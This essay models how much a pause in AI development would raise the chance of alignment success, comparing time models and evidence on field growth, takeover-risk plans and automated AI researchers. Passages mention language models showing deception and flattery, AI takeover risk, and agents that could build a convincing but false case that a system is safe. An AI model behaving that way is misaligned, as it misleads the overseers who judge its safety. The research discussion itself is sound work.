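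The most useful thing to take from medicine is the habit of asking about the mechanism before choosing a scale. The optimist should explain which failures the programme would prevent, and the pessimist should check whether those are the failures behind the 1%. If the answer remains unclear, the pessimist can weight the possible results, as with any mixture. Suppose the pessimist gives a 60% chance that the programme removes an independent requirement, a 30% chance that it works as in the threshold model, and a 10% chance that it opens an independent route. The new estimate is

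0.6 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 2.9% + 0.1 × 50.5% ≈ 6.8%.

About three-quarters of this comes from the possibility that the programme could succeed where current methods fail. Investigating that possibility would therefore improve the estimate far more than deciding between 1.5% and 2.9%.

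## Calculating what extra research time adds

Choosing a scale helps only if you already have an estimate of a programme's effect at one baseline. People usually have no such estimate for ten more years of research, so they have to derive one from a view of how research leads to success. A time model is that view written as a formula for the probability of success after a given amount of research.

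We can compare time models by applying each to the same case. Researchers start work on alignment in year zero. Without a pause, advanced AI arrives in year ten, and alignment has a 1% chance of success by then. A pause delays the AI's arrival until year twenty. Researchers put in the same effort every year, except in models where effort varies. All estimates are made in year zero, before anyone knows how the first ten years will turn out. Depending on the model, the chance of success by year twenty ranges from 1% to about 41%.

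### One discovery at a constant rate

Suppose alignment needs a single discovery, and in every year that researchers lack it they have the same chance *h* of making it. They fail over *t* years only if they fail in each of them, so

P(success within *t* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

A 1% chance of success over ten years means that (1 − *h*)¹⁰ is 0.99, so *h*, the chance of success in each year, is about 0.1%. Over twenty years the chance of failure is 0.99², or 98.01%, so the chance of success is about 2.0%.

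The second ten years are like another independent route with a 1% chance of success, and small independent chances nearly add. This also works for single years, since twenty yearly chances of 0.1005% sum to 2.01%, which is 0.02 percentage points above the exact answer. Even over a century, adding gives 10%, close to the formula's 9.6%. At this rate, reaching a 50% chance would take about 690 years.

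The same model raises a 50% baseline to 75%, as the pause advocate expected. But it raises the pessimist's estimate only from 1% to 2%, because a low chance of success over the first ten years implies a low rate in the next ten.

In this model, past failures don't change the chance of future success. Researchers who have failed for ten years still have a 1% chance of succeeding over the next ten. This fits a search in which researchers learn nothing from failed attempts, and it may also fit some theoretical problems. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on how much the benefit of extra work varies between problems, mentions a finding that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year.

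People may also be unsure of the rate. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 2% chance that researchers have a 50% chance of making the discovery in any ten years, and that otherwise no amount of research will succeed. The baseline is again 1%, but twenty years give 2% × 75%, or 1.5%. The second decade adds less than the first because it matters only if the first decade failed, and that failure makes it more likely that research can't succeed. Uncertainty about a constant rate always keeps the twenty-year chance below 2%, double the baseline, so anyone who expects the chance to more than double needs a model in which later years add more than earlier ones.

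### Several discoveries, all needed

Later years of research can add more than earlier ones if alignment needs several discoveries. Suppose it needs three, and researchers look for all of them at once. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of making all three is the product of their separate chances. If they are also equally likely, each must have a 21.5% chance by year ten for the product to be 1%. If each arrives at a constant rate, ten more years raise its chance to 38.4%. Each chance grows by a factor of almost 1.8, so the chance of making all three grows by a factor of about 5.7, from 1% to 5.7%.

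Discoveries often have to come in order, because nobody can look for the second one without understanding the first. Let *λ* be the average number of discoveries per year. The total time until the third discovery then follows an Erlang distribution, the distribution of a sum of waiting times that all have the same constant rate. The formula for three discoveries is

P(success within *t* years) = 1 − exp(−*λt*) × (1 + *λt* + (*λt*)²/2).

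The three terms in the last bracket correspond to making zero, one or two discoveries, which is too few to succeed. For the chance of success to be 1% by year ten, *λt* must be 0.436, or one discovery every 23 years on average. By year twenty, *λt* has doubled to 0.872 and the chance of success is 5.8%. The result here is therefore almost the same whether the discoveries come in parallel or in order.

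For a general number of discoveries *k*, the chance when *λt* is very small is close to

(*λt*)ᵏ / *k*!,

where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Doubling the time then multiplies the chance by 2ᵏ, which is 8 for three discoveries. At a baseline of 1% the factor is 5.8, because *λt* isn't small enough for the approximation. It rises to about 7 at a baseline of 0.1% and 7.5 at 0.01%.

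| Discoveries needed | Average time between discoveries | Chance in year twenty | Factor for very small baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 years | 2.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 67 years | 3.6% | 4 |
| 3 | 23 years | 5.8% | 8 |
| 5 | 7.8 years | 11.7% | 32 |
| 10 | 2.4 years | 31.6% | 1,024 |

A pause helps more when alignment needs more discoveries because every row has the same 1% baseline. A field that needs ten discoveries and still has a 1% chance of making them in ten years must be making one every 2.4 years, so after twenty years it can expect to have about eight. The advocate's 26% falls between the results for eight discoveries (23%) and nine (27%), so it would be about right for a field that needs eight or nine discoveries and makes one roughly every three years.

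If researchers work independently, the rate *λ* is proportional to the number of researchers. The formula depends only on the rate multiplied by the time, so doubling the number of researchers helps as much as doubling the time. Ten times as many researchers over the original ten years would raise the chance of success from 1% to 81% if alignment needs three discoveries, or to 9.6% if it needs one. Adding researchers eventually helps less, because a project that is almost certain to succeed has little room to improve.

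Unlike the one-discovery model, this one lets people see progress before success. Researchers who reach year ten with none of the three discoveries have a 1% chance of succeeding over the next ten years, the same as when they began. With one discovery they have a 7% chance, and with two, 35%. The 5.8% estimate averages over these cases and the 1% chance that they have already succeeded. Once people can count the discoveries in year ten, the figure for that count is a better estimate than the average.

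### Odds that keep doubling

The threshold model, in which alignment succeeds if research reaches a certain quality, becomes a time model if expected quality rises by the same amount every year. The log-odds of success then also rise by a constant amount each year, so the odds double at regular intervals:

new odds = old odds × 2ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of doublings in the extra time. Suppose the odds double every 2.5 years, a figure chosen only for illustration. Ten years contain four doublings, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, which is a probability of 13.9%.

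The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Odds that double every ten years give 2.0% in year twenty, the same as one discovery at a constant rate. Doubling every five years gives 3.9%, and doubling every year gives 91%. A pessimist who accepts this model but has no reason to choose a particular doubling time learns very little from it.

If the odds of success keep doubling every 2.5 years, most of the gain from a ten-year pause would come late. The first year would add only 0.3 percentage points, while the tenth would add 3. A second ten-year pause would raise the chance from 13.9% to 72%. People who judged the first pause by its early years would greatly underestimate its value.

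These are advance estimates of the chance of success given a certain amount of time. They don't predict how anyone's estimate will change over time, since nobody can expect new evidence to raise their estimate. Someone who believes in a doubling time of 2.5 years should already give a 13.9% chance of success to a world that has twenty years.

Research quality might rise steadily because researchers use one another's tools, or because the AI systems they study come to resemble the ones they worry about. It might rise faster if AI systems do the research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the view that alignment research speeds up along with AI's abilities, so that most of the work could happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. On that view, the value of a pause depends on whether it lengthens that period, and an earlier pause may add little. The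 paper argues that structural barriers would hold back automated alignment research even if the systems were intelligent enough.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

The advocate argued for adding on the grounds that researchers have done so little work on alignment. The clearest formal version of this argument is a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount of effort to solve, and that any less effort produces nothing.

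His test for this kind of ignorance is that people give no more than a 30% chance to any tenfold range of difficulty. Let *x* be the smallest amount of effort that might be enough and *y* the largest. Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the probability evenly between them on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold range has the same width. The chance of success by the time researchers have put in a total effort *z* is then

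P(success by *z*) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose the range covers six orders of magnitude, so that *y* is a million times *x*. Each tenfold range gets about 17% of the probability, and each doubling of total effort adds log 2 / log 1,000,000, or 5.0 percentage points. Going from ten to twenty years of steady work doubles the total effort, so the chance of success rises from 1% to 6.0%.

A doubling adds the same number of percentage points wherever it starts, as long as it stays inside the range. Two people might agree about the width of the range and the work done so far, but disagree about where the range begins. They would have different baselines but expect the same gain from a pause, so one might go from 1% to 6% and the other from 50% to 55%. The advocate was therefore right that ignorance about a young field can make the gain from research additive.

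But ignorance about how hard alignment is also limits how much research can add. If each doubling of research added 25 percentage points, four doublings would raise the probability of success from 0% to 100%, and the hardest version of the problem would take only 16 times as much work as the easiest. Believing that assumes fairly good knowledge of how hard alignment is. With an evenly spread probability that passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, a doubling can add at most about 9 points, which would take the pessimist from 1% to 10%.

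The gain per year also shrinks as work accumulates. Differentiating the formula shows that one more unit of effort adds

1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten years into the work, another year adds about 0.7 percentage points. After twenty years it adds half as much, and after a hundred years less than a tenth of a point. The first ten-year pause adds 5.0 points, a second would add 2.9 and a third 2.1. If the field already had fifty years of work behind it, the first pause would add only 1.3 points. The advocate's argument therefore weakens every year that researchers follow the advice.

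The width of the range has a limited effect on the result. A range of three orders of magnitude would give 11% in year twenty, and a range of twelve would give 3.5%. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applies the model to AI safety and notes that halving the range from six orders of magnitude to three can change the value of extra work by at most a factor of two. He also warns that his conclusions depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and could change a lot if returns diminished at a different rate.

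Someone who knows even less about how hard the problem is would use a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. Each doubling of effort then removes the same share of the remaining chance of failure. If that share is 5%, the pessimist's chance of success again rises to about 6%. Cotton-Barratt points out that a Pareto distribution implies that enough effort is certain to solve the problem, which isn't true of some problems.

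The calculations so far assume the same effort every year. If effort grows exponentially instead, the total effort to date also grows exponentially, and Cotton-Barratt shows that the model then gives a constant chance of success each year. If total effort doubled every five years, a ten-year pause would contain two doublings and add 10 percentage points, giving 11%. A steady stream of results can therefore come either from steady effort with a constant rate of discovery or from rapidly growing effort with diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt recounts that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher favored the second explanation for science as a whole, because first-rate discoveries had increased at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. The two explanations imply different outcomes for a pause during which funding stops growing.

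The even spread fails when people know something about the limits on how much effort the problem could take. Suppose a project consists of one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part that always takes 1,000 units of effort. The first 1,000 units cannot complete the project, and much of the probability of completing it may lie just beyond them. If safe AI needed at least 15 years of testing, regardless of the method researchers found, the first five years of the pause would add nothing to the chance of success, but the next five might add far more than an even spread implies.

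### Failure that shrinks by a fixed share

Some calculations start from the probability of failure and assume that it falls by a fixed percentage each year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which asks when to switch on a superintelligent system, uses 10% a year as an illustration. With a more cautious 5%, the pessimist's chance of failure after ten more years is

0.99 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.593,

so the chance of success is about 41%. At 10% a year it would be 65%.

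The pessimist applies the 5% annual fall to a 99% probability of failure, so the first year of the pause alone adds almost 5 percentage points to the probability of success, about five times as much as the previous ten years combined.

This is the same formula as for one discovery at a constant rate. In both cases a fixed share of the remaining failure disappears every year, and the probability of failure in year twenty is

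0.99 × (1 − *h*)¹⁰.

With *h* at 0.1%, failure falls to 98%, and with *h* at 5% it falls to 59%. The calculations are otherwise the same, but the 0.1% comes from what the pessimist expects of the first ten years, while the 5% is a new assumption about the next ten and is about 50 times as high. Any other claim about the pause implies its own value of *h*. The advocate's 26% requires 2.9% a year, and the pessimist's 50% requires 6.6%.

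### Would the model have predicted the baseline?

One way to test an assumed rate is to apply it to the first ten years as well. If the chance of failure starts at 100% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, the chance of success in year ten is about 40%. A pessimist who puts that chance at 1% can't also believe that research reduces the chance of failure at that rate during the first ten years. Anyone who applies the rate only from year ten onward has to explain what changes then.

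The pessimist in the original dispute explains that the extra years would go to the new design instead of to supervision. If so, the 1% chance for supervision is poor evidence about what those years would achieve. The case would be different if someone had picked 5% a year simply because it seemed small.

Subtracting the baseline from each of the other models' results gives the chance that success comes in the second ten years and not in the first. For one discovery at a constant rate, this is about 1 percentage point, the same as for the first ten years. It is about 5 points for three discoveries and 13 points for odds that double every 2.5 years. Using either of the larger numbers requires a reason to expect the second decade to be so much more productive.

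In the model with three discoveries, the reason is that partial progress carries over. People can also check this model before year ten, because it implies a 35% chance that researchers will have made at least one of the discoveries by then. In the model with doubling odds, the reason is that quality keeps rising towards the threshold. Going back ten years from the 1% gives a chance of about 0.06% in year zero, which is the estimate someone should have given if AI had been about to arrive before any research had begun.

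The model of unknown difficulty does worse. For its chance of success to be 1% after ten years, the range of possible difficulties has to begin at 8.7 years of work. Researchers would then have no chance of solving the problem in eight years but some chance in nine. Someone who doesn't know the difficulty to within a factor of ten can't know the start of the range that precisely. If the range began at one year of work, the chance in year ten would be 17%, far above the pessimist's baseline.

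A pessimist could still keep the 1% by doubting that the solution lies in the range. Cotton-Barratt allows for this doubt with a separate factor, the chance that the problem can be solved with the amounts of work in the range. If the range starts at one year of work, that factor would have to be 6%, since 6% of 17% is 1%. But the same factor would also reduce the gain from each doubling from 5 points to 0.3, so the pause would raise the chance only to 1.3%.

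This is awkward for the advocate, who accepted the pessimist's 1% chance of success without a pause and argued only about how much extra research would add. If researchers know almost nothing about how hard alignment is because they have barely started, that is a reason to doubt that the chance is as low as 1%. It is a weaker reason to expect that doubling the effort would help a lot.

Passing this test doesn't prove much, because a baseline is only one number. Adjusting the rate can make the three-discovery model fit 1%, and it could do the same for a model with two discoveries or ten. The second number in each model, such as the number of discoveries, the doubling time or the width of the range, has to come from another source.

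### Work that takes a fixed number of years

In most of these models, more researchers can make up for less time. Soares describes an exception in *A note about differential technological development*, which argues against research that brings advanced AI closer even if it also helps with alignment. He imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 person-years into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding researchers can't shorten them.

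If that is the only way to succeed, success is impossible before year 25 and certain afterwards, given enough people. Delaying AI from year 10 to year 20 then adds nothing to the chance of success. The pessimist's 1% would have to come from the possibility that this account is wrong and alignment is easy enough to solve in ten years, which a pause doesn't make more likely. But if AI would otherwise arrive in year 16, a ten-year delay would move it to year 26 and raise the chance of success from almost zero to almost 100%.

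Someone who thinks alignment takes a fixed amount of research time may not know how long that is. Suppose the pessimist gives a 1% chance that ten years is enough and spreads the remaining 99% evenly over every length from 10 to 50 years. The pause covers a quarter of that range, so it raises the chance to about 26%, the advocate's figure. This may be the most natural way to defend that figure, but it assumes that fifty years would certainly be enough, which is a much more specific claim than that researchers have done little work. The gain is also smaller when the baseline is higher. An optimist who gives 50% to ten years being enough, and spreads the other half over the same range, would go from 50% to 62.5%.

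Soares calls his example a toy, but he does think uninterrupted time is the scarce resource. He expects that many people can work in parallel to observe how AI systems behave, but that a theoretical understanding of minds has to develop one step at a time. A commenter under the essay objects that its examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, whereas engineers can divide up their work, as they did on wartime technology. The reply is that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. If both are right, time is the main limit until someone finds a workable framework, and the number of researchers matters more after that.

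Another commenter estimates the value of lengthening the period between when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and when it becomes strongly superintelligent. Each doubling might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. This model is logarithmic, like Cotton-Barratt's, but it uses time instead of effort and has a much smaller gain per doubling. One reply rejects the premise, arguing that if developers build superintelligence before anyone understands it, the period has a negative length, so there is no time to double.

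There are general reasons to expect limits on parallel work. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a group that chooses the best of its members' separate proposals. For many distributions of quality, the expected quality of the best proposal grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of proposals. If quality is normally distributed, the best of ten proposals is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5, and the best of a thousand 3.2. A single thinker with the same total effort can do at least as well, because they can make the same separate attempts and can also build on earlier ones.

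In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) makes a related argument about research in general. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes with any number of today's engineers and today's tools, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. This limits how much research effort people can use at once, although better tools for dividing the work, such as accurate simulators, raise the limit. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually constrained research more than this limit has, but that could change if AI systems make research labour plentiful. A pause would then give researchers time for steps that have to happen in order, which a larger workforce could not provide.

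### Comparing the results

The table also shows the models' results for a baseline of 50%. The discovery models then use a higher rate, calculated from that baseline. None of the models gives both of the advocate's figures, a rise from 1% to 26% and one from 50% to 75%.

| Time model | From 1% | From 50% | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If ten years aren't enough, success takes 25 | 1% | 50% | Comparable theories took decades, however many people worked on them |
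| One discovery at a constant rate | 2.0% | 75% | With steady effort, researchers solve comparable problems as often in late years as in early ones |
| Three discoveries, all needed | 5.8% | 90% | Researchers listed the missing pieces in advance and have since found one or two |
| Difficulty spread evenly over six orders of magnitude | 6.0% | 55% | Comparable problems took wildly different amounts of work, and results slow down unless effort grows |
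| Odds double every 2.5 years | 13.9% | 94% | A measure of research quality keeps rising by the same amount each year towards a known threshold |
| Failure falls by 5% of itself each year | 41% | 70% | The pause lets researchers start work they couldn't do before, and results come much faster than in the first ten years |

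## Checking the time model against evidence

A 1% baseline fits all these time models, so choosing between them requires other evidence. The constant rate of discovery is the easiest to check, because mathematicians usually know when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled.

### How long conjectures stay open

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 page by the research group AI Impacts, reports how long conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia have taken to resolve. The group used a method from medical statistics that takes account of open problems as well as solved ones. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely, and a constant rate of discovery produces exactly this kind of curve. The chance of settling a given conjecture within ten years is then

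1 − exp(−10 × ln 2 / 117) ≈ 5.8%.

A typical remembered conjecture has an 11.2% chance of being resolved within twenty years. The pessimist's 1% per decade implies a half-life of about 690 years, so the pessimist expects alignment to take about six times as long as such a conjecture. If alignment needed two independent results of this kind, the chance of having both would be 0.33% after ten years and 1.2% after twenty. The pessimist's estimate lies between the figures for one result and two.

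These numbers are weak evidence. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high, or if it was hard, which would make the rate look too low. Mathematicians have also become far more numerous over the centuries, so the constant rate could hide diminishing returns, as Rescher believed of science as a whole. A conjecture is also a precise statement that a proof can settle. Nobody has stated the alignment problem that precisely, so researchers would have to formulate it as well as solve it.

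The historical rate may already be out of date, even for mathematics. Scientific American reports that language models have helped solve some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In at least two cases, a model wrote an original proof for an unsolved problem with little human help. If AI made all such research ten times as fast, the chance of settling a conjecture within ten years would rise from 5.8% to 45%.

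### Person-years and the size of the field

Labour may be a better measure than calendar time when the number of researchers changes. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares alignment with older problems in person-years, using rough estimates that its author got from language models.

| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
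| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| Alignment and AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The range for alignment is wide because the models' estimates differed. One model's estimate of the total was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another's was 12,000 to 26,000, and the author found no clear reason for the gap. The geometric mean of the whole range is about 10,000 person-years.

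Steam-engine safety had received that much work by the 1880s, when engineers had nearly finished. Rocketry had received it by about 1950, when a crewed Moon landing still seemed decades away. The essay's author thinks alignment today looks less advanced than steam-engine safety did in the 1880s but more advanced than rocketry did in 1950, and so guesses that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety but easier than Apollo. This guess depends on an impression of how close the field is to finished, which can't be derived from the number of person-years.

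*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in a 2022 estimate. The technical figure fits a growth rate of 21% a year, which would bring it to about 730 in 2026. McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. A commenter noticed that the new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that the new version includes more organisations and inflates the early years by counting each organisation at its present size from the year it was founded.

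The pause advocate's premise was that researchers have done very little work on alignment. Ten thousand person-years is about 0.3% of the work that went into Apollo, but between a third and two-thirds of the work that went into steam-engine safety. Whether that is very little depends on how much work alignment needs, and the premise was meant to help estimate that. The total is also growing quickly, doubling every 3.6 years at 21% annual growth.

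Combining the growth rate with the person-years gives a rough time model. Starting from 10,000 person-years, the total would reach about 67,000 after ten years and 450,000 after twenty. If AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, a ten-year pause would turn failure into success if alignment takes an amount of work between those two totals. Suppose the required amount lies between 30,000 person-years, the top of the steam-engine range, and 3.3 million, the bottom of the Apollo range, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success is then 17% without the pause and 58% with it.

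A pessimist who puts the chance of success at 1% must reject most of this picture, perhaps because they think alignment resembles P versus NP, where progress depends on an idea that extra staff can't reliably produce. If they give the steam-to-Apollo picture a weight of about 6%, and assume no chance of success otherwise, their overall chance is 1%. The pause doesn't change that weight, so it multiplies the chance of success by the same factor as before, raising it to 3.4%.

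The steam-to-Apollo range also implies more knowledge than Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance allows, since it gives almost 50% to a single tenfold range of difficulty and his limit is 30%. Under that limit, ten years of 21% annual growth in the number of researchers would add at most 25 percentage points, which is the advocate's figure. If the number of researchers stopped growing when the pause began, the gain would be at most 14 points. The advocate therefore needs to assume both that the field has barely started and that it grows to nearly seven times its size over the pause.

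McAleese thinks a few thousand people can make progress on a major technical problem, and cites rough figures of 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Both projects succeeded, and people tend to remember successes when choosing comparisons. The examples show that a few thousand researchers can be enough, but we can't calculate a probability of success from them without knowing how often similar projects failed.

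### Judgements that tie risk to lead time

Experts can also estimate the effect of time directly. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each for a different level of political will for safety work. Plan A uses strong international cooperation to secure about ten years for safety research and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety work. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that is otherwise mostly unwilling to help, and Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

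If success means avoiding a takeover, moving from Plan E to Plan A raises the chance of success from 25% to 93%. The table shows how the same change would affect the estimate of a pessimist who gives Plan E a 1% chance.

| Measure | Change from Plan E to Plan A | Result from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 68 | 69% |
| Success ratio | 3.7 | 3.7% |
| Odds ratio | 40 | 28.7% |
| Failure ratio | 0.093 | 90.8% |

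The odds ratio comes close to the pause advocate's 26%, but this doesn't support the advocate, because Plan A differs from Plan E in international cooperation, safety spending and the speed of AI progress as well as in time. A world where governments cooperate this closely would probably be safer even without the ten years.

If lead time alone explained the difference, the probability of failure would have to fall by about 21% of its current value every year, or the odds of success would have to double every 1.9 years. Suppose time accounts for half of the gain in log-odds, and political will and effort for the rest. The odds ratio for time is then 6.3, which raises the pessimist's 1% to 6.0%. Greenblatt's endpoints don't determine how much of the gain comes from time. To isolate that share, someone would have to estimate the risk at different lead times with the same level of cooperation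 and effort.

Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, even though Plan A has the lowest risk. The value of working on a plan depends on how likely that work is to bring the plan about, as well as on how much the plan would reduce risk.

Forecasts of risk conditional on AGI's arrival date have a similar weakness. Suppose forecasters give alignment a 20% chance if AGI arrives before 2030 and a 5% chance if it arrives after 2040. They may expect an early AGI to be a language model, which they consider fairly easy to align, and a late one to have an unfamiliar design. Delaying AGI by ten years might raise the chance from 20% to 25% for the language model and from 5% to 8% for the unfamiliar design. Delay would then improve the odds for either design, even though the forecast chance of success is 15 points lower for the later arrival.

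The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If forecasters think AGI will arrive late mainly in worlds where competent governments slow it down, they may give those worlds a high chance of success for reasons mostly unrelated to research time. A better question would change only the date: if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030 and governments delayed it until 2040, how much would the chance of success change?

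### Adding or multiplying human and AI research

The head counts above include only people. AI systems increasingly do research too, and the value of a pause depends on how their work combines with that of humans. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online essay, distinguishes two possibilities. Let *H* be the human contribution and *A* the AI contribution. In the additive model,

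total research = *H* + *A*,

and alignment succeeds if the total is large enough, whoever did the work. In the multiplicative model, people mainly direct and judge the work of AI systems, so

total research = *H* × *A*,

where *H* now measures how well people understand the problem and *A* how much research the AI systems can produce for each unit of that understanding.

Suppose *H* is 10 when AI systems take over most of the work. Suppose also that they contribute 990 units in the additive model and multiply human understanding by 100 in the multiplicative model, so the total is 1,000 in both. If ten extra years of human research beforehand double *H* to 20, the additive total rises to 1,010 and the multiplicative total to 2,000. With difficulty spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, those years add 0.07 percentage points to the chance of success in the additive model and 5 points in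 the multiplicative one.

In the multiplicative model, doubling human understanding adds the same 5 points no matter how much work the AI systems do, as long as the total stays within the range of possible difficulties. In the additive model, early human research matters less and less as AI output grows. People who expect most useful safety work to happen at the last minute, when AI can do it, are implicitly using the additive model.

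One reply to the essay accepts that oversight will limit progress but doubts that human expertise in each problem will be the bottleneck for long. It recommends working on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Better oversight would let developers use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe, which would speed up research on every problem. In the formula, it raises the amount of *A* that people can safely use. The essay's author objects that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to hold it constant, and that doing so would itself require fundamental research. The counterargument is that a safety team could compare how much two particular plans worry it without agreeing on a probability.

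Another commenter calls language models a "competence multiplier", but adds that some people's competence may be negative. The commenter gets useful answers only on subjects where they almost know the answer already, because the models often give convincing wrong answers first. If human judgement is bad enough, more AI research could make the outcome worse. Neither model allows this while both contributions are positive.

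### What automated researchers can do

Some alignment research now runs with almost no human involvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five AI agents to retrain small language models to remove a known fault. The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and shared the result with the others. The teams continued until progress stopped, for at most 48 hours.

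The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements across several tests, so a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents knew nothing about.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat this as evidence that agents can find many promising methods, rather than as a direct contest.

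In a comparison more relevant to the two models, thirty new runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty others that chose their own direction. If human guidance multiplied the agents' work, good guidance should have helped. But every run could draw on published human research, and humans had already chosen the faults and the tests. When the experimenters removed the literature review from a run on flattery, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 29.4% with the review. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

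Even a reliable difference wouldn't show whether the literature adds nearly 9 points or multiplies the result by 1.4. That would require repeating the comparison with more and less AI labour. The literature's contribution would be additive if its benefit stayed constant as AI labour increased, and multiplicative if the benefit grew in proportion.

The success also extends to a larger model. In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research or to problems without good tests.

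Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied that harder kind of work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing resources for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work.

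The agents did all the engineering, but both papers received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, abandoned them after small or artificial tests, and then kept polishing negative results. Their own AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both left more than half of the model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, although it used up its budget early.

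Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the project's collaborators didn't always overestimate AI beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and the agents solved nearly all of them.

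This failure fits the multiplicative model, in which a large amount of AI labour achieves little without good judgement. It also fits an additive model in which current AI contributes almost nothing to open-ended research. The study had no comparison run in which an experienced researcher regularly redirected the agent, so we can't tell from it how much human judgement would have multiplied the agent's output.

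Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect human judgement to remain a bottleneck in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that alignment research includes important tasks which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. These include deciding which research directions deserve resources, what a test reveals about a more capable system, and how much evidence many related results provide together. AI agents with the same training may repeat one another's mistakes, so their agreement could provide little extra evidence. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could then produce a convincing but false case that a system is safe. More research would raise people's confidence more than it raised the chance of success.

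Together, the experiments suggest that AI speeds up the parts of alignment that researchers can measure much more than the parts they can't. How this changes the value of a pause depends on whether we measure its benefit as a difference or a ratio. In the earlier example with three independent discoveries, a ten-year pause raised the chance of making all three from 1% to 5.7%. Now suppose automated researchers make two of the discoveries almost certain by year ten but can't help with the third. The chance of success is then about the chance of making the third, which is 21.5% without the pause and 38.4% with it. The pause now adds 17 percentage points instead of 5, but it multiplies the chance of success by 1.8 instead of 5.7. If AI could soon make the third discovery as well, and people could tell that it was right, the pause would help little by either measure.

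## Using and reporting the estimate in a decision about delay

A time model gives a chance of success without a pause and a chance with one. To decide whether the pause is worthwhile, people also need to know what success is worth and what waiting costs. If success is worth *V*, and an action raises its probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ without changing *V*, the action gains, on average,

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*,

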